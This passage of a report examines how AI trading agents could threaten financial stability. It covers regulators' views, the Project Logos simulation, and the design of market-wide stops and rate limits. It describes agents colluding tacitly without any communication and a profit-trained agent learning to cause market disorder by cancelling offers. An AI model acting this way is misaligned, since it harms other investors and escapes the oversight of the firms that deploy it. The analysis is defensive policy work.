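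Such cooperation doesn't require any communication. Suppose two algorithms both have information that a share is worth more than its price. If both buy slowly, the price stays low and each earns $10 a round. If one buys quickly, it earns $14 and the other earns $4. If both buy quickly, each earns $7. In a single round, buying quickly is always more profitable. But if each algorithm responds to a rival's quick buying by buying quickly in every later round, the one that started it gains $4 once and then loses $3 a round. Restraint pays if:

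chance of another round ≥ (14 − 10) ÷ (14 − 7) ≈ 57%

Each algorithm can detect the other's quick buying from the price, so neither needs to send a message.

Algorithms may also end up trading slowly because they learned badly. An algorithm that loses money by chance the first few times it buys quickly may stop doing so, and never discover that buying quickly is profitable on average. If its rivals have the same bad luck, they all trade slowly, which looks like an agreement even though none of them is punishing the others for trading quickly.

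A supervisor at one firm would find it hard to notice either pattern, because the firm's algorithm would be making money, trading cautiously and staying within its limits. Laws against price-fixing also usually require some kind of agreement, and here there may be none.

The simulations show that collusion can happen, but not that it would be common. In a simulation, researchers can run the same algorithms against one another for as long as they like. In real markets, firms replace their programs, new competitors arrive and conditions change before an algorithm has finished learning. Collusion would also mainly make trading more expensive for everyone else, rather than cause a crash. It would threaten stability if, for example, market makers' algorithms learned to withdraw their offers together.

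### Profit from disorder

Market disorder may be profitable for an agent trained only to make money. Suppose a market maker's agent earns one cent a share on a million shares in a calm hour, or $10,000. In a disorderly hour, it trades only 300,000 shares but earns six cents on each, or $18,000. If the agent sometimes unsettles the market by canceling its offers, training could reinforce the habit, even though nobody at the firm asked for it.

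One remedy is to change the agent's goal. Breeden suggests studying whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. In this example, a penalty of more than $8,000 for each disorderly hour would remove the incentive. But the agent doesn't cause most disorder, and if it pays the penalty whenever it trades in a disorderly market, it may learn to leave at the first sign of disorder. The market would then lose a buyer when it most needed one. A better penalty would depend on how much of the disorder the agent had caused, but regulators took months to work out this kind of responsibility after the Flash Crash.

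Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, as CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reported. But none of the market accidents described earlier came from an agent that had learned to cause disorder.

Human traders face the same temptation. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, discussed it in a speech published on 11 November 2026. According to Legal 500, he called the arrival of AI agents a "new age of delegation" but said that the risk of an agent pursuing different goals from the person it works for was an old one. The threat of prison can deter a human trader from manipulating prices, but with an AI agent, the threat of punishment has to deter the people who choose its goal and decide whether to keep it running.

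### The Bank of England's position

Hall's earlier speech, *Monsters in the deep* (2024), explored two ways firms' AI models could threaten financial stability. In 2026 the Bank said more about the risk and how it might respond.

In April the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Breeden told the committee that the Bank was running scenario analysis and simulations and would test for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

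Much of the Bank's concern about AI that spring and summer was about a possible fall in AI-related asset prices, and had little to do with trading agents. In April, the Financial Policy Committee judged that such a fall could do more damage in future, because companies were borrowing more to build AI infrastructure. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, added that hedge funds had borrowed much more to invest in shares. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) quotes the Bank's warning that "correlated momentum-driven positions" could make a fall worse. The warning applies to investors who had bet on AI companies, whether a person or a program placed their orders. The two risks could combine, since many agents might react alike to a sudden loss of faith in AI companies.

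Breeden discussed trading agents in her speech on 30 June. She said existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that having a human in the loop "for all agent actions" was "unlikely to be realistic". Because she was referring to all actions, a firm could still require approval for large or unusual trades, or let an agent propose a strategy that a person approves once. Cyprus Mail took the speech as the first signal from Breeden that AI needed its own regulation, but she said only that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability "may be needed".

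Some firms had reached a similar view before her. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants at three meetings the Bank held in late 2025 said managing AI risks should rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. They also doubted that firms could keep checking models by understanding their inner workings. These firms want to adopt AI, so they would benefit from rules that don't require a person to approve each action. Their point about speed is still correct, and experiments on automation bias suggest that such approval would often be a weak check.

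Hall was more cautious about new rules. He stressed governance, transparency and accountability, and wanted firms to ensure that agents comply with existing regulations. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) reports that Hall nonetheless thought agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity.

By late November, the Financial Policy Committee thought that firms still made only limited use of AI agents in the functions on which the financial system depends. It wanted safeguards to grow as firms give their agents more authority, Business Quarter reported. This approach is reasonable if regulators can see how much authority agents have, but a survey with 105 full responses gives them only a rough idea.

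### Project Logos

*Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes an experiment in which language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The BIS is owned by central banks, and its partners in the project are the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project was still under way in June 2026.

The researchers plan to compare language models with managers that follow fixed rules under the same conditions. They want to see how the models interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The comparison is useful because rule-based programs can also sell at the same time, as they did in 2010. If the language models' decisions were no more correlated than those of the rule-based managers, the case for special restrictions on AI would be weaker.

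The project studies how managers allocate money, so it should reveal more about selling that builds up over hours or days than about crashes that last seconds. People have a better chance of intervening in the slower selling.

A simulation can show that an effect is possible and which conditions make it stronger, but not how often it would occur in a real market, where firms keep their instructions and data private and people may switch off an agent when they dislike what it does. Reports of real failures would help estimate this. The FCA has said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500.

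### What a market-wide stop would need

Breeden also raised the possibility of a market-wide control that could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She suggested exploring it in simulations but did not set out a design. A working version would have to solve several problems seen in earlier failures.

A trading halt specific to AI-driven crashes would require a person or program to detect that AI was the cause. Existing halts don't require this because they respond to a price fall whatever its cause. Suppose a monitoring program recognises 95% of the days on which faulty AI is driving a crash and raises a false alarm on 1% of other days. If such a crash happens once in 1,000 trading days, or about every four years, the program will raise roughly ten false alarms for each correct one. Regulators would also need to know which orders came from AI agents. It would be hard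 to define which orders count when an agent suggests a trade, a person approves it and a conventional execution algorithm places the orders.

An official would need the authority to stop trading before the cause was certain. Knight Capital kept losing money while its staff looked for the fault. But an official who stops a national market by mistake will face angry investors and perhaps lawsuits, which is a reason to wait, so market officials would probably need legal protection like that proposed for grid operators after the 2003 blackout. A preset trigger would avoid the hesitation, but it would have to rely on something simple enough to measure, such as price.

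The stop would also have to cover enough of the market. If it applied to shares but not to futures or funds based on them, sellers would move to whatever was still open. Exchanges have a central computer that can stop matching orders, but much trading in bonds and currencies happens directly between dealers, with no single place to halt it. A stop would leave some firms with half-finished trades. An agent that had bought shares and was about to sell futures as protection would be left holding the shares without that protection.

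National borders make the problem of scope harder. Citigroup's mistaken basket in 2022 contained shares from 13 countries, and an agent could trade in as many. Even within the United States, futures trading stopped about a minute after share trading in March 2020. A program as fast as Knight's router could complete 90,000 trades in a minute. Breeden called for cooperation through the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, and through the G7. The Board has set out 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, in areas such as testing and management oversight. An agreement to stop trading at the same time would also need common triggers and a tested way to communicate within seconds.

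Regulators might instead ask the companies that provide AI models to cut off access. Because there are so few large providers, this could affect many firms at once, in several countries. It would also disable their research and customer service, and perhaps the tools their staff needed to understand the crisis. An accidental outage at a large provider could have a similar effect on any market where agents had become important buyers.

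Restarting trading safely after a halt might be the hardest part. An auction can gather buyers and sellers, but if the same agents return with the same data and goals, they may sell again. Their owners would need time to find out what had gone wrong, and a hurried repair could make things worse, as it did at Knight. Exchanges could readmit agents in stages, with small order limits at first, while other traders resumed normally. Someone would have to decide which agents were fit to return, probably without a full explanation of what they had done.

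### Whether a stop could make things worse

A trading halt prevents people who need to sell from selling. A hedge fund that has borrowed to buy shares may have to repay its lender the same day. If it can't sell those shares, it will sell something else, which spreads the selling to a market that was calm. Fear of being unable to sell can also lead people to sell before a halt, which is known as the magnet effect.

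Stopping only the AI agents would leave people free to trade but could remove the buyers. The next table gives a made-up case in which agents place half of the sell orders and three-quarters of the buy orders.

| | Sell orders | Buy orders | Shortage of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stop | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| From AI agents | 500 | 600 | None |
| After stopping AI agents | 500 | 200 | 300 |

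When a market is short of buyers, stopping a group of traders reduces the shortage only if the group is selling more than it buys. For example, if agents account for half of all selling but buy even more than they sell, stopping them could increase the shortage by half. An official would need live figures for the group's buying and selling, and the right decision could change within seconds.

Halting trading for everyone and reopening with an auction avoids this mistake. But share exchanges in several countries already do this after a large enough fall, whether or not AI is involved. A special stop would therefore add the most in markets that have no halts, or before prices have fallen far enough to trigger one.

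Breeden also suggested limiting trading without stopping it. In the earlier example, one model leads 100 funds to try to sell $2 billion of shares when buyers will take only $500 million. If a rule let each agent sell at most a fifth of its holding per hour, the funds could sell no more than $400 million in the first hour, which the buyers could absorb. The funds' staff would then have time to check why their agent was selling, and other investors would have time to decide whether the price was attractive. The rule would hurt a fund with a good reason to sell quickly, which would need five hours to sell everything and might get a worse price at the end.
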